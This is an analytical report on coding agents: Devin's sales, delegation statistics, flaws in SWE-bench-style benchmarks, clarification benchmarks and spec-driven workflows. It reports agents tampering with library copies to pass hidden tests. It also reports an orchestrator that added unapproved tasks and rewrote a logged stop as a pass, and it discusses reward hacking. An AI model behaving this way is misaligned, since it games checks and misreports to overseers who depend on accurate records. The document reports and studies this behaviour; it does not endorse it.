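Companies clearly want Devin, but Cognition's sales give little evidence that they want it to own whole tasks. Growth did not speed up when Cognition began to offer more ownership. Revenue grew by somewhere between 15% and 20% a month from May to September, and by about the same from September to December. Bots can account for little of the growth in the second period, since they launched on 17 November with dozens of early customers, so the $1.4 billion mostly shows demand for the Devin that came before them. Investors valued Cognition at about 53 times its run-rate revenue in May and September and only slightly more, about 56 times, in December. Bots may still turn out to be very popular,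 since Cognition calls them its fastest-growing product and early customers' use rose tenfold in two weeks.

Devin was already doing more than a narrow implementer, because customers could give it a ticket and get back a pull request. It is hard to tell how much they valued its interpretation of the ticket and how much they just wanted the code. Sales were also rising for other reasons. Lari Hämäläinen, a partner at the consultancy McKinsey, says that many AI coding tools were useful only for narrow tasks until late 2025, when more capable models began to handle longer work. Better models would raise sales whether agents owned whole tasks or only implemented instructions. About a fifth of Devin sessions now involve security, which Cognition links to attackers' use of AI to find weaknesses in software. A company that needs to fix a hundred known vulnerabilities quickly may be happy with an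 agent that does exactly what it is told.

Cognition charged for Devin's working time whether or not it produced a working fix. When Journal du Net's *Devin, l'IA de code qui remplace (presque) totalement les développeurs* tried Devin in April 2026, a unit of computing cost $2 to $2.25 and corresponded to about 15 minutes of active work, or $8 to $9 an hour. Cognition has since replaced those price plans, and customers can now give each Bot a budget and compare it with the results. Employers pay human engineers for their time too, so charging by time doesn't prove that Devin can't own a task. But under those plans the customer carried the risk of failure, regardless of what the advertising said about responsibility.

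Citi, the American bank, is Cognition's best-known large customer, with 14,000 engineers using Devin. Cognition credits Devin with "driving 30% savings" in what Citi spends on technology vendors. On the bank's October earnings call, which Shao quotes, Citi's chief executive, Jane Fraser, said that Devin had made in-house development more efficient, that Citi had been bringing work back in-house, and that its spending on vendors had fallen by 30% as a result. Citi was therefore replacing outside companies, at least in part, with its own engineers using Devin. This is good evidence that agents save money, but it gives little reason to think the bank wants them to decide what to build, since thousands of its engineers tell them what to do.

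Business Standard reported in September that OpenAI's Codex and ChatGPT Work together had more than 35 million weekly users, up from about 5 million for Codex alone in June. The figures show that many people will give an AI a goal and wait for a finished product. But the use of coding agents may not have risen sevenfold, because the September figure includes ChatGPT Work, which did not exist in June and which people use for spreadsheets and slides as well as software.

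Products that keep the programmer closer to the work have also done very well. In August SpaceX bought Anysphere, which makes the AI code editor Cursor, at a valuation of $60 billion. Cognition, which makes Devin, was valued at $48 billion a month later. According to Journal du Net, Cognition designed Devin to need as little human feedback as possible, while Cursor, Claude Code and Codex expected some along the way. That contrast has faded as all of them have added more autonomous features. The two valuations are also not strictly comparable, because buyers usually pay extra to take over a whole company. Still, Anysphere's higher valuation suggests that customers did not want agents that own whole tasks above all else.

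### What customers keep for themselves

The Microsoft survey showed that developers mostly want to keep the final say. But they seldom sign the contracts, and their managers may disagree.

For managers, the best evidence is what they pay for alongside the agent. In November Cognition formed an alliance with McKinsey to sell Devin to large companies. According to *Cognition and McKinsey team up to sell Devin to large companies* (Dina, 2026), McKinsey helps the client choose its most important engineering projects and redesign its teams, while Devin does engineering work and returns it for review. These clients are buying human help with their priorities along with an AI that writes code.

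The two companies cite a McKinsey survey, conducted between April and June 2026, of 334 people who run product or engineering teams. AI had more than doubled productivity at the top quarter of organisations, but productivity had fallen at 30% of organisations. Both companies make money by helping others use AI better, so they benefit from these results. Still, such uneven results suggest that buying a capable agent is not enough to raise productivity. Dina's account of the survey doesn't separate companies that hand over whole tasks from those that use AI mainly for completion, so it doesn't show which approach raises productivity more.

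OpenAI's researchers are probably the most enthusiastic users of coding agents. They have early access to very strong models and don't pay for them personally. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), published in November, reports that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices. The company also asked researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 30% of their team's computing power. In a separate question about staff, it was 40% of the team. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career human engineer and a model from 2024, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

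Yet these researchers, who will spend thousands of dollars a day on agents, rarely let them choose what to work on. An earlier report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026), sorted the text the company's agents produced between January and August by kind of work. Every kind had grown, with large increases in technical help and in monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. This measure somewhat understates planning, because a decision takes much less text than a program. But OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

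AI may be starting to contribute ideas as well as implement them. For GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September, the researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with all the central ideas and said AI had helped implement them. For GPT-6.2 Astra, two months later, they described developing some ideas in conversation with Codex. One researcher's idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a modification. Another researcher had "no confidence" that people would stay ahead at generating ideas for long.

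### How much agents finish alone

An agent must be able to finish a task to own it. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

Success depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of those that involved launching them. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) also gives figures of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. The lowest figure, 25%, was for writing the software that runs finished models for users. That software is harder to write than most tickets at most companies, but the result is still awkward for companies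 selling an AI software engineer, because the agents did much better at monitoring and communication than at this kind of software engineering.

OpenAI warns that some of the improvement since March may come from researchers changing which tasks they delegate. If they have learned to avoid tasks that agents fail at, the figures exaggerate the agents' progress. The figures could also understate it, because the September report found that researchers were handing over longer and higher-level tasks than before. The report also found that more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months had needed at least one human intervention.

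An agent that fails half the time can still be worth buying if its work is quick to check. Suppose a task takes an engineer three hours, the agent succeeds 46% of the time, and the engineer spends half an hour checking the result and redoes the task if it is wrong. The engineer then spends an average of 0.5 + 0.54 × 3 = 2.1 hours per task, saving almost an hour. If checking takes an hour and a half, the average rises to 3.1 hours, and the agent wastes time. The longer checking time is plausible, since OpenAI's researchers complained that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of correcting. A customer might therefore gain more from an agent whose work is easy to check than from one that takes on bigger jobs.

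The clearest measurement of how often agents own whole tasks comes from Google DeepMind's October 2026 safety report on its Gemini 4 Argon model, which the Russian article *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026) summarises. AI wrote more than 75% of DeepMind's production code, but developers had handed only 11.9% of pull requests entirely to an agent. The rest still needed work from a person. The first figure measures code and the second measures pull requests, so one can't simply be subtracted from the other. People also checked every change before release.

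Vendors and their customers usually publish figures for how much of their code AI writes. Google's share of new code written by AI rose from 25% in October 2024 to 75% in April 2026, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. Cognition says Devin's share of the company's code rose from 13% to 89% in the five months to May 2026. Ramp, a finance company, built its agent on top of Linear, and the agent writes more than 60% of the pull requests Ramp merges. Any of these figures could come from a company where people make every decision and the AI only writes the code, or from one where the AI chooses what to build and people only glance at the result.

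The share of changes at DeepMind that are fully delegated to agents rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September. It will reach half by the spring of 2030 if it keeps gaining the same number of percentage points each month, or around the start of 2028 if it keeps growing by the same percentage each month. Two measurements are too few to choose between these projections, and a much better model could bring the share to half sooner than either predicts.

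## How benchmarks test whole-issue resolution and understanding of intent

The companies' figures depend on which tasks people chose to hand over. A benchmark removes that choice by giving every agent the same tickets, and a program grades the results. SWE-bench, the best-known benchmark for coding agents, uses real issues from GitHub. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 133 studies, explains that resolving issues became a representative test of autonomous software engineering because it covers practical maintenance from end to end. But an agent can get a high score by understanding what the requester wanted, by guessing well or by remembering the answer, and the score alone doesn't show which.

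### How SWE-bench works

To build *SWE-bench*, Jimenez, Yang and colleagues (2023) started with about 90,000 pull requests to 12 popular Python projects. They kept the ones that maintainers had merged, that resolved a reported issue and that changed the project's tests. They then ran those tests before and after applying each fix, and kept a pull request only if at least one test went from failing to passing. This left 2,294 tasks.

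For each task, the agent receives the text of the issue, which averages 195 words, and a copy of the project from before the fix. It returns a patch. The grader applies the patch and runs two sets of tests the agent has never seen. The fail-to-pass tests failed on the old code and must now pass, which is supposed to show that the patch fixes the problem. The pass-to-pass tests passed before and must still pass, which shows that the patch hasn't broken anything they cover. The task counts as resolved only if every test passes.

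The best model in the original paper, Claude 2, resolved 1.96% of the issues. A search program picked out some files, and the model wrote a patch from those, without working in a loop as today's agents do.

SWE-bench tests whether an agent can resolve a ticket, which is a bigger job than completing a line but a smaller one than looking after an area of the code. It leaves out some of what an owner does. Every issue in the set is one that the maintainers decided to fix, so an agent never has to recognise that a complaint describes deliberate behaviour and leave the code alone. Reasoning about a change's consequences affects the score only where somebody has already written a test for them, and nobody uses the patched software afterwards.

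### Why guessing pays

The hidden tests come from the original fix. Its developer usually wrote them to check that one solution, not to accept every solution that works.

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user points out that a function has a "copy" option but ignores it, and asks, "Is there anything I am missing?" An engineer could reasonably make the option work or remove it. The maintainers decided to phase it out. The hidden test passes only if the program warns users about this in the exact words the maintainers chose while discussing their fix, and the agent can't see that discussion.

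A good engineer who knew the project might have realised that the maintainers would want to phase the option out, which would be intent recovery, but nobody could have worked out the wording of the warning. On SWE-bench, an agent that gets either wrong fails the task. The agent also has nobody to ask. If it stopped and said that the issue had two reasonable readings, it would score zero, while an agent that picked a reading at random would sometimes score.

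OpenAI tried to remove such tasks. It had 93 Python developers review 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks, with three people rating each one, and excluded a task if any of the three reported a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. After also removing tasks with other faults, OpenAI had discarded 68.3%, and it chose 500 of the rest to form SWE-bench Verified. The score of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on Verified. Verified has a larger share of easy tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, so the original had understated agents' ability.

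### The audits of Verified

Verified scores became standard in announcements of new models. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting them and advised other developers to do the same. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and that the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models.

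Engineers examined 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the tasks, was a test that accepted only one way of writing the fix. In one task, a user wanted diagrams from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, to show type information. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the issue never mentions, so a working solution that uses any other name fails. Another 18.8% of the tasks had tests for behavior that wasn't in the description. In one case, the developers of the mathematics library SymPy had fixed three issues in a single pull request. The agent saw only one of the issues, but the tests covered all three.

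About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are flawed. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, a perfect engineer would score about 84%, about three points above the 80.9% that the best model had already reached.

Some models already had information about the maintainers' fixes, which could let them solve a task without working out what the maintainers wanted. The projects are public, so model developers probably trained on their code and later history. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One, from the web framework Django, needed a new option named `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly call for. In its reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this option in a later version. Gemini 3 Flash, given only the ID of another Django task, reproduced details of the issue and the complete fix.

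Aggarwal and Hu (2026), in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, checked all 500 tasks for tests that are too strict. They gave two language models each task's description and tests, and asked whether every reasonable fix by a competent developer would pass. Both models answered no for 23% of the tasks. In one of these, a Django form crashes when someone enters an enormous year. The issue asks only that the form stop crashing, but the test also requires it to return the text "0-0-0".

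The 30 best agents on the public leaderboard resolved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. The flagged tasks could just be harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the strict tests and then regraded 2,186 failed patches, of which 61% passed. Some of those patches may still be wrong, because loosening a test can let incorrect patches through. When they forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of failed patches passed. Even so, strict tests seem to have lowered the top agents' leaderboard scores by as much as 12 percentage points.

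Other tests are too lax. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 Verified tasks with insufficient tests and added better tests. Aggarwal and Hu also cite a study of patches by the same 30 agents, in which stronger tests rejected about 20% of the patches that had passed the original tests. A Verified score therefore includes some wrong patches and leaves out some right ones, and these errors may not cancel out.

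### SWE-Bench Pro and the price of fairness

When OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, it recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from the data company Scale AI. *SWE-Bench Pro* (Deng, Da and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 tasks from 41 projects, 731 of them public. The real fixes average 107 lines across four files, compared with 33 lines across fewer than two files in SWE-bench.

To avoid unfair failures, people rewrote each issue and added a list of requirements based on the tests. Where the tests call a function by name, the task also gives the name. One task comes from Open Library, a project to create a web page for every book. The issue is about adding Google Books as a backup source of information when Amazon has none. Under the added requirements, the backup should run only when a request has two particular settings switched on, the program must log a warning if Google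 Books returns several matches, and one new function must be called `stage_from_google_books`.

This is close to what a narrow implementer would receive. Deng and colleagues say they evaluate models on implementing a change from detailed instructions, "rather than their ability to resolve ambiguity". When they ran two models without the added requirements and names, GPT-5's score fell from 25.9% to 8.4% and Claude Opus 4.1's fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to tests that reject valid alternatives, but some of it could equally come from agents misjudging what people wanted. These results can't separate the two explanations.

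Any benchmark that grades with hidden tests has to trade fairness against measuring how well an agent infers intent. If the task description leaves out something the tests check, an agent can fail for making a sensible choice that the maintainers didn't make. Adding those details makes the test fairer but leaves the agent less to infer, and inferring intent is what separates an owner from a narrow implementer.

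OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that scores on Pro's public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. This overstates how much the models improved. The 23.3% matches a run by Deng and colleagues that capped each model at 50 turns and $2. In the same paper, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 17.6% under this cap but 42.7% in the main results. Copying also raised some later scores. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, had already dropped Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

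In July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of Pro and stopped recommending it. An automated review found 27.4% of the public tasks broken, and a separate review, in which five engineers examined each suspect task, found 34.1% broken. OpenAI's overall estimate was about 30%. Overly strict tests and missing information were still among the main faults, despite the added requirements. An independent audit on the forum LessWrong, *swe bench pro is even worse*, found 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable and argued that Pro tests whether a model can "read maintainers' minds" or has memorised the tasks.

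Scale AI and Reflection AI then repaired the benchmark, changing or removing 480 of its 731 tasks (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026, *SWE-Bench Pro V2*). In 119 cases, the main repair was to state in the instructions a requirement that the tests already checked. For instance, the instructions for a program that lists installed apps said to use the name of the app's folder when no other name was available. Two agents therefore reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". The new instructions say to remove ".app".

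They also tested each repair with an engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the real fix. The engineer had to solve the task from the edited text alone, and the edit was accepted only if that solution passed the hidden tests. This is good evidence that the repaired descriptions are sufficient to solve the tasks.

On the 642 tasks that remain, Claude Opus 5 scores 99.4%, GPT-6 Astra 96.9% and the weakest model tested 87.2%. The agents had no internet access except to the model itself, so they could not look up the fixes, although some may have memorized them. The results suggest that current agents can write the code for nearly any change of this size once somebody has said exactly what it should do. They don't show whether the agents could have worked out for themselves what the change should do.

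Writing new tasks doesn't eliminate underspecified descriptions. The DeepSWE benchmark's 113 task descriptions were written from scratch and reviewed, yet *TestJack* (2026) classes 29 of them as underspecified.

### Leaving the gaps in

Several benchmarks from 2026 keep the missing information missing and try to measure how well agents cope.

One such benchmark is SWE-RPG, the source of the OpenRefine ticket. Zhou and colleagues drew its 163 tasks, 113 bug fixes and 50 new features, from 31 Python and Java projects. The average request is missing 4.53 requirements. Of these, 1.21 concern what the change should do and how far it should reach, and nearly one concerns interfaces, meaning how other code will call the new code.

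The researchers ran three coding agents with six models each, and the agents could not ask anyone for help. They resolved 31.5% of the tasks on average, and the best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%. For each failure, another model compared the agent's record with the list of requirements and a reference plan to judge where the agent first went wrong. Depending on the combination, 24.5–46.0% of all runs failed on requirements. This was the most common failure for most combinations, ahead of faulty code (7.4–37.4%) and faulty plans (5.5–17.8%).

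Attributing each failure to its earliest mistake makes that result more likely, because understanding the request comes first. An agent that missed a requirement and also wrote bad code is counted only as having missed the requirement. The model does seem to apply this rule reliably, since its classifications matched those of human reviewers in 46 of 50 sampled failures.

The same model can also fail in different ways in different harnesses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro resolved about 40% of the tasks in both Codex and Claude Code. In Codex, 26.4% of its runs failed on requirements and 23.9% on the code. In Claude Code, 40.5% failed on requirements and 7.4% on the code. So intent recovery doesn't depend only on the model, and a company may be able to improve it without training a new model.

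Claude Sonnet 5 averaged less than 30% on SWE-RPG but scored 93.2% on the repaired version of Pro. Unstated requirements may explain only part of this gap, because the tasks are different, half of SWE-RPG's are in Java, and its tests come from merged fixes, like those of SWE-bench. Zhou and colleagues checked that the tests target the intended behaviour, but such tests can still reject a good alternative. All three agents were weaker on interfaces, code structure and data formats than on the purpose of the change. The first three are the areas where the maintainers' choice is most likely to be one of several good ones, as with `get_annotation`, so some apparent failures of understanding may be cases where the agent made a different good choice.

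### Whether a good enough plan exists

Zhou and colleagues also prepared a reference plan for each task, and their method of checking it is directly relevant to the narrow design. An AI agent read the issue, the project and the merged fix, then wrote a plan of about two steps covering what to change, where to change it, and which constraints to respect. A coding agent followed each step, and a model judged whether the result did the same thing as the matching part of the merged fix. If it didn't, another agent revised the plan. Two of the researchers reviewed every plan that passed this check.

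Each of the 163 tasks therefore has a written plan from which a coding agent can reproduce the fix. This supports the idea that an AI can implement a fix if someone else does the thinking.

But the agent that wrote the plans had already seen the solution, and the plans were revised until they worked. A product owner or engineer who writes a specification before the fix exists has neither advantage. The tasks had also been heavily filtered before the check, and the set shrank from more than 200 to 163 when the researchers validated the requirements and plans. The check shows that a sufficient plan can exist for these tasks, but it doesn't show that a person could have written one in advance with reasonable effort.

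### Asking instead of guessing

Engineers can ask questions instead of inferring everything from the code, but agents rarely do. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) cites a study of real coding sessions in which users corrected or rejected the agent's output 44% of the time, while agents asked for clarification only 1–2% of the time.

Dialogue SWE-Bench turns the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified into conversations. The agent starts with a short request that leaves out the important details. A language model plays the user. It has the full issue but not the fix or the tests, and the agent can send it messages while working on the task. The benchmark grades the agent's patch with the usual hidden tests.

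The open-source agent OpenHands resolved an average of 32.9% of the tasks across four models from 2025. King and Flanigan raised this to 46.9% by instructing the agent to list what it needed to know and ask for whatever was missing. In one task, the user wanted a function to accept either nothing or a set (a collection without duplicates). The agent suggested converting other collections into sets. This was wrong, but it led the user to state a requirement they hadn't mentioned, that the function should report an error instead. A rival agent assumed that callers would supply the right type, and so got the function wrong.

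Stronger coding models didn't always do better at this. GPT-5 scored 58.0% with the new instructions, slightly below the smaller GPT-5-mini at 58.8%. GPT-5 sometimes asked too many questions. On a fix that should have taken less than 15 minutes, it sent the user a long list and got answers to two. It never returned to the question of how to handle invalid input, and handled it incorrectly.

On a sample of 50 tasks, King and Flanigan also made the user unavailable after the opening request, and GPT-5's score fell from 58% to 44%. That is still surprisingly high given how little information the agent had. The agent may have worked out the missing details from the code, but since these are Verified tasks, it may also have memorized the fixes.

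In *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 150 software tasks from SWE-Bench Pro and 150 database tasks from another benchmark, and planted three to five gaps in each. The gaps are missing values, vague requests or contradictions. One software task, for example, includes instructions to show only the strongest confidence rating for each security weakness and to keep every rating. The researchers chose gaps that are nearly impossible for an agent to fill by searching or guessing, and many become apparent only once it has started work. The agent can use a tool to ask a simulated person, who gives the missing information if the question is about one of the gaps and otherwise replies "irrelevant question".

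An agent could find every gap by asking about everything, so Trinh and colleagues also score the questions. Precision, P, is the share of questions that concern a real gap. Recall, R, is the share of gaps that the agent's questions resolve. The combined score is 2PR / (P + R), which is low if either one is low. An agent that asks 50 questions to resolve four of five gaps has R = 0.8 and P = 0.08, so its combined score is about 0.15.

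With all the information supplied, four leading models from early 2026 solved 67–85% of the software tasks in at least one of three attempts. When they had to decide for themselves whether to ask for missing information, they solved 1–9%. The drop is so large partly because a model that leaves even one gap unresolved fails the task. Gemini 3.1 Pro resolved 36% of the gaps in software tasks. If its chance was the same for every gap, it would resolve all four gaps in a typical task 1.7% of the time in one attempt, and about 5% of the time over three. Its actual score was 5.3%. The models therefore noticed a fair number of the gaps, but far from all of them.

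The models also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex seldom detected that anything was missing. Claude Opus 4.6 often did, but in 45% of one category of its failures on database tasks, it detected that it was stuck and still submitted an answer.

*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on larger jobs. Its 100 tasks are based on real software projects from the freelance site Upwork, each of which cost the client at least $4,000. The agent reads an incomplete request and questions a simulated client for as long as it chooses. It then builds the software without further contact. In a separate run that starts from the same conversation, it answers questions about what the client wants. This lets the researchers distinguish misunderstanding of the client from bad programming.

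GPT-6 Astra did best, delivering working software for 67% of the projects and scoring 87.5% on the questions about requirements. The weakest of the nine models delivered working software for 39% of the projects. When a model answered a question about a requirement correctly, its software met that requirement 86–91% of the time, compared with 34–68% when it answered incorrectly. Models occasionally misunderstood even what the client had told them in full. The instructions told the agents to clarify critical details, so SWE-Clar is a better test of how well they ask when prompted than of whether they would ask unprompted.

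Several of these benchmarks tested the same model with different amounts of information. For HiL-Bench, the table gives results on software tasks only.

| Benchmark and model | Incomplete request, no answers | Able to ask | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5 | 8.4% | – | 25.9% |
| Dialogue SWE-Bench, GPT-5 | 44% | 58% | – |
| HiL-Bench, Claude Opus 4.6 | about 5% or less | 9.4% | 69.1% |
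| SWE-Clar, GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| SWE-Clar, GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The rows aren't comparable because their tasks and rules differ, but within each row, more information always helps. In SWE-Clar, asking questions recovered more than half of what the models lost by starting from an incomplete request, but they still did much better when given the requirements. So for now, a model works best as a narrow implementer with a complete specification, assuming somebody can write one. The gap is already smaller than HiL-Bench suggests, and it will probably shrink further, since Trinh and colleagues also trained a small model to ask better questions.

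### Working out a wish and pursuing an outcome

An agent that resolves tickets without help has to infer what the person who wrote the ticket wanted, because tickets leave so much out. This doesn't imply that selling such agents means building the kind of AI that the safety case warns about, one that learns to steer events towards distant goals.

Suppose the calendar agent has to decide whether travellers should get their reminders in their home time zone. The right answer is whatever the product owner would say after thinking about it, and it is settled before the agent writes any code. The agent can look for evidence in the code and old tickets, or ask, and then act on what it learns. By contrast, an agent that pursues a distant outcome, such as keeping users subscribed for six months, can succeed by doing anything that keeps them subscribed. That includes things the product owner would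 never agree to, such as hiding the cancel button.

The difference matters most when people change their minds. If the product owner decides that reminders were a bad idea, an agent trying to do what the owner wants has no reason to resist, but one trying to keep users subscribed might have a reason if reminders bring people back.

Developers can also train a model to recover a user's intent without rewarding it for distant outcomes. Trinh and colleagues gave their small model 0.3 points for each question about a real gap and subtracted 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of the task, the model received up to one more point, depending on the share of gaps it had found. It got better at asking questions and at solving the tasks, and training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks. Unlike MONA, which rewards only the current step, this method included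 a final reward that depended on a whole series of actions, but no reward depended on what happened to the software after the task.

Training against hidden tests is more worrying. Deng and colleagues note that developers can use SWE-bench-style tasks for reinforcement learning as well as for measurement. A model trained that way is rewarded for satisfying the grader, which differs from doing what the requester wanted when the tests are too strict. The model might learn to predict arbitrary choices like "0-0-0", or to interfere with the grading. Dan and colleagues caught agents doing something like this during evaluation. Some agents that couldn't download a fix altered the stored copies of outside libraries or supplied fake versions, and neither change showed up in the patch. This kind of cheating takes several steps, but its goal doesn't extend beyond the test.

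The ability to infer intent could also make a badly trained model more dangerous. Inferring what a product owner wants from a one-line ticket takes a lot of knowledge about people, and the same knowledge would help a model persuade or mislead them. A clear specification doesn't remove that knowledge, just as it doesn't remove goals the model picked up in training.

The distinction is clearest for ordinary tickets and gets weaker as the job gets broader. If someone asks for TSV import to keep its spaces, the agent can make that change and stop. But someone who tells an agent to take care of importing, or to keep users happy, wants an outcome that lasts for months. An agent that understands this request perfectly and accepts it will pursue a distant outcome, because the person asked for one. None of these benchmarks covers such a job. They all stop when the tests have run, so a high score is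 no evidence of whether an agent would pursue distant outcomes.

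## Ways to keep the implementer narrow, and what they cost

Coding models do much better when they receive complete requirements, so even companies unconcerned about safety have a practical reason to keep them narrow. Someone has to write those requirements, and in most commercial and research systems built since 2024, another model does much of that work.

### Specifications first

In spec-driven development, the agent works from a written specification instead of a chat. GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI* (2025) introduced Spec Kit, a free toolkit that divides the work into four phases. First, a person describes what they want and why, and the agent expands this into a specification of who will use the software and what counts as success. Second, the person names the technologies and constraints, and the agent writes a technical plan. Third, the agent breaks the plan into small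 tasks that it can test separately, and finally it writes the code. The person should check the result of each phase before the agent starts the next. GitHub points out that a request such as "add photo sharing to my app" may leave out thousands of requirements, which a model that goes straight to the code has to guess. With Spec Kit the model still has to guess, but it writes its guesses down for a person to review.

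Amazon's Kiro works in a similar way. According to Kiro's *Concepts*, it generates separate files for requirements, design and tasks. In Kiro's own example, the developer of an online craft shop types "Add a review system for products", and Kiro produces requirements for viewing, creating, filtering and rating reviews. Filtering may well be a good idea, but the model added it without the developer mentioning it.

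Whether people stay in charge of the intent therefore depends on how carefully they read the specifications. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners and analysed 99 Reddit posts and comments and 266 active public projects. Agents drafted most of the specifications. Most interviewees who had not released their own tool read specifications only partly or had other agents review them. Those who read every specification in full typically worked in organisations where product managers and senior engineers reviewed specifications together. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the comments on particular lines of a specification. People may have discussed the specifications elsewhere, but the interviews suggest that many didn't.

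Practitioners also skip specifications for much of their work, commonly prompting the agent directly for small tasks and bugs. One said urgent fixes leave "no time" for the process. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 82% of the specifications in their sample describe new features. A change like the three-in-the-morning fix would usually go straight to the agent. This design is therefore least common for the bug reports that companies most often use to advertise their agents.

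Most practitioners found agents more reliable with specifications, though they couldn't separate this benefit from improvements in the models. One team on Reddit used specifications for months and "couldn't prove it improved the code". A specification drafted by a model can also help a person work out what they want, provided they read it. Several interviewees used the agent's drafts this way, and one reads each draft asking, "is that what I want?"

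Atlassian, which makes the issue tracker Jira, describes a process with more human work at the start. A team of five was building an application for planning employees' pay. The engineers walked through a prototype together, wrote down the edge cases they noticed and agreed on a design. They then refined the scope and acceptance criteria with a planner agent, which wrote the tickets that coding agents worked from.

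The team produced about 180 tickets per engineer, compared with about 43 on a similar product another team built traditionally. A language model, without being told which product each ticket came from, rated 83% of the new tickets ready for an agent, against 6% of the traditional ones. Atlassian has an interest in showing that tickets matter, and the score measures how well the tickets read, not whether the finished application suits its users. Still, the fourfold difference in tickets per engineer gives a rough idea of how much writing it takes to keep an implementer narrow.

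The design also lost information. While working on one ticket, the agents often noticed bugs and shortcuts elsewhere in the code, but they had no easy way to record them, so later sessions kept finding the same problems.

Even a good specification has gaps, and coding agents tend to fill them. Thoughtworks' *How agentic AI is reshaping software implementation* describes a business platform that an agent built entirely from plain-language requests. Although Thoughtworks stresses that people decided what to build, the agent chose the architecture and added password hashing and short-lived login tokens that were not in the specification. Those choices were sensible, but an agent that fills gaps without asking will sometimes choose badly, and a reviewer will have nothing in the specification to check the choice against.

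### An executor that sees only its task

Abdo and Brom (2026) studied a much stricter process in *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow*. They had designed it and used it themselves on nine pieces of work, including a Fortran program, two books and the paper itself. The user has to approve each document before the next stage begins. An orchestrator agent then gives each task to a new executor agent, which receives only that task, a fixed paragraph about scope and a list of files it may change. After each block of tasks, the orchestrator compares the project folder with its earlier state and must stop if it finds a change that no task declared.

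The executor mostly kept to its list. The orchestrator flagged undeclared changes in 11 of 247 checks. The executor caused only one of these, by running an extra syntax check that left some files behind. A program that synchronised the folder with the cloud caused six. The executor also broke other rules, for instance by once rewriting code nobody had asked it to change.

Abdo and Brom had no comparison group, so the list may not explain the good behaviour. They cite a small experiment by Qu and colleagues that had one. In that experiment, a coding agent never went beyond the request when the prompt stated what was in and out of scope, but did so in 17.1% of runs without that statement.

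The orchestrator caused more trouble. It asked Abdo and Brom whether to replace the figures in a book chapter, took an ambiguous reply as consent, and added four tasks to a list they had already approved. A reviewing agent warned that nobody had approved the new tasks. Within two minutes, the orchestrator edited the tasks and sent them to executors without asking for approval. Abdo and Brom later objected and told it to restore the old figures. When the next check flagged that reversal, the orchestrator recorded a stop, then seconds later ran a script to change the record to a pass. The script changed the wrong line, so the stop stayed in the log.

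In this case a narrow executor gave no protection, because it carried out tasks that the orchestrator should never have written. Following instructions closely can also cause problems when a document is out of date. Abdo and Brom cite a study of 320 runs in which agents that received no correction followed an outdated instruction file rather than the existing code in about 90% of their choices.

Writing tasks this precisely took several attempts. The reviewing agent checked each document against a fixed list of defects, and its reports survive from four projects. In all four, it found at least one defect serious enough to block progress in the first version of both the specification and the task list. Common complaints were technical claims without evidence and success criteria too subjective to check. In several cases, a task left a decision to the executor, which can turn an implementer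 into an owner. Nobody established how many of these complaints were justified. The reviewer alone processed at least 11.7 million tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, to check 20 documents.

### Fixed pipelines

Another way to narrow an implementer is to stop it from choosing its next step. *Agentless* (Xia, Deng and colleagues, 2024) took this approach when most researchers were building agents that chose their own steps.

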